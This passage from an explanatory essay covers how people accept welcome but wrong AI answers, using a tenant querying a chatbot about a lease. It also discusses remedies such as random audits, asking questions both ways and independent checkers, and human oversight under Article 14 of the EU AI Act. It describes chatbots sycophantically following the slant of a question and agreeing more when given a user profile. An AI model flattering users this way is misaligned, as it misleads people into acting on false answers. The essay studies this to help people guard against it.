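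A rule to check answers only helps if people follow it. The students in Skitka's study who had learned that they must check every instruction still followed more than half of the wrong ones. The tenant could make her own rule harder to break by putting the lease on the desk before she types, or by promising to send a friend photographs of the clauses.

### Leaving some checks to chance

An organisation that handles many AI answers can check a random sample of them. Suppose a housing charity's advisers use a chatbot to read leases, and hope to give tenants good news. A colleague randomly picks 100 welcome and 100 unwelcome answers that the advisers accepted without checking, and compares each with the lease. If the chatbot is as sycophantic as the one in the earlier example, and gets 15 per cent of its welcome answers and 5 per cent of its unwelcome ones wrong, the colleague should find about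 15 errors among the welcome answers and five among the others, a gap that would seldom arise by chance.

The advisers could not learn this by checking only the answers they found suspicious, because they would miss the errors they had been pleased to accept. The sample must also be larger than 20 answers of each kind. At that size, the colleague would expect three errors in one group and one in the other, and chance could easily produce that difference.

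Random checks are common in auditing and quality control, but the experiments on AI advice have not tested them as a remedy for wishful acceptance. They work poorly for a tenant with only one lease to check. If the AI wrongly answers yes to her question and she reads the lease only when a die lands on six, she has a five in six chance of acting on the error.

### Putting the question both ways

A sycophantic chatbot gives the answer that the question suggests, so the tenant can check it by asking twice. In one conversation she asks which clause lets her leave early, and in a new one she asks which clause makes her stay until the end. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong and she has to read the lease.

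Suppose the lease does not let her leave early, and the chatbot follows the slant of the question 30 per cent of the time. Otherwise it gives its best answer, which is right 90 per cent of the time and doesn't change with the wording. If she asks only the hopeful question, she has a 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37 per cent, chance of being wrongly told she can leave. If she also asks the question with the opposite slant, both answers wrongly tell her she can leave only when the chatbot gives its best answer and that answer is wrong, which happens 7 per cent of the time. In another 30 per cent of cases, the chatbot follows the slant of each question and the answers contradict each other.

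Rewording the question can't expose the remaining 7 per cent. If the chatbot has the wrong version of the standard form, it will misread clause 14 however she asks. Two answers that agree are therefore evidence that the chatbot wasn't flattering her, but only weak evidence that it is right.

*FramingQA* and *This Treatment Works, Right?* showed that models can change their answers when the wording changes, which supports the first half of this remedy. Neither tested whether people make better decisions after asking both ways. When the answers conflict, the tenant will have a fluent argument for each side and may keep the one she prefers, so she should decide before asking that she will read the lease if the answers conflict.

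She can also avoid revealing her hopes by pasting in the lease and asking what it says about ending the tenancy early, including any conditions, without mentioning the new flat. She would have to start a conversation without stored memories, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the user made inappropriate agreement more common. The chatbot may still guess what she hopes for, because people who ask about leaving early usually want to. A neutral question also doesn't change how she reads the answer.

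### Considering the opposite

The best-known remedy for biased reading comes from Lord, Lepper and Preston's *Considering the Opposite* (1984). People who supported or opposed the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Without special instructions, they rated the study that supported their view more highly and became more convinced of that view. Telling people to be as objective and unbiased as possible did not help. A third group was told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This group showed little of the bias.

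The second instruction worked better, presumably because it told people what to do. The tenant can use it by imagining that the chatbot had written, in the same confident tone, that clause 14 does not let her leave. She would then look for an exception, a condition or an amendment. If she looks for the same things when the chatbot says she can leave, she will probably find the words about the landlord's consent. In the card puzzles of Dawson and colleagues, people who disliked a rule were better at finding the card that could refute it. Considering the opposite applies some of that scepticism to a claim one likes.

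*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces this method to medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Claims that researchers have tested it with AI need some care. Buçinca and colleagues made participants decide first, wait or click a button, but did not require any of them to consider why the advice might be wrong. The 2026 paper still appears to credit them with showing that this requirement makes people rely less on wrong advice.

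The method can also backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list ways in which a past event could have turned out differently. Those who had to list many found it hard and became more inclined to see the actual outcome as inevitable. The tenant should therefore look for one or two ways in which the yes could be wrong, not ten. If she asks the chatbot for them, it may offer weak objections that leave her more confident.

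### A checker with no stake

The tenant's friend doesn't care whether the tenant moves, so she has no reason to check a yes less carefully than a no. The tenant should give her the lease and the question, but not the chatbot's answer or the news about the other flat. The friend reads the lease and writes down her own answer and the clause it rests on before the two compare answers. In Skitka's experiment, by contrast, both partners watched the same screen, including the aid's messages.

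Even though the friend is indifferent to the answer, she may misread clause 14 for the same reasons as anyone else, and she has less to lose from a careless reading than the tenant does. She may also guess from the tenant's voice which answer the tenant is hoping for.

A second AI doesn't hope for a particular answer, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two chatbots each get 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong 1 per cent of the time and both are right 81 per cent of the time, so an answer they agree on is wrong in 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2 per cent, of cases. Now suppose they were trained on similar texts, and when one is wrong the other is also wrong 60 per cent of the time. Both are then wrong 6 per cent of the time and right 86 per cent of the time, so an answer they agree on is wrong in 0.06/0.92, or about 6.5 per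 cent, of cases. The second opinion has removed only about a third of the risk, though the user may feel that it has removed nearly all of it.

Experiments with advice from several AI systems support this worry. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams abandoned correct answers much more often when the systems agreed on a wrong one. The trademark lawyer who put his brief through three rounds of AI review still cited 14 cases that did not exist.

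Someone with the opposite stake can check a welcome answer better than someone with no stake. The landlord will lose money if the tenant leaves early, so he has a strong reason to find the words about consent. Before giving notice, she can ask him whether he agrees that clause 14 lets her leave. If he says no, she should ask which words he relies on and read them herself, because his hopes could mislead him too. If the chatbot wrongly tells her that she can't leave, she should not rely on him to correct it, because the mistake benefits him.

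### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law mentions automation bias but not wishful acceptance. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

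Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Training and warnings about errors have had mixed results, so awareness alone may not achieve much. Vicente and Matute also point out that the law calls for human supervision without defining what makes it adequate.

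When a system is used to identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Checking separately matters because partners who shared a screen in Skitka's experiment helped each other very little.

Under Article 14, overseers should watch for a tendency to follow the machine. The article does not mention what they want to be true. A person can avoid that tendency and still favour the answers she wants, so the article doesn't clearly cover wishful acceptance, even though accepting a wrong output because she likes it is arguably a form of over-reliance.

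Suppose a benefits official under pressure to find fraud accepts every flag the system raises without checking it, but rechecks every case the system clears and often overrules it. To see the problem, an inspector would have to count the checks on flagged and cleared cases separately. An inspector who counted only how often the official overruled the system would think him too sceptical to defer to it.

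Article 14 does not help the tenant in any case. Asking a general chatbot about one's own lease is not a high-risk use, and the Act does not treat someone who uses AI for private purposes as a deployer with oversight duties.
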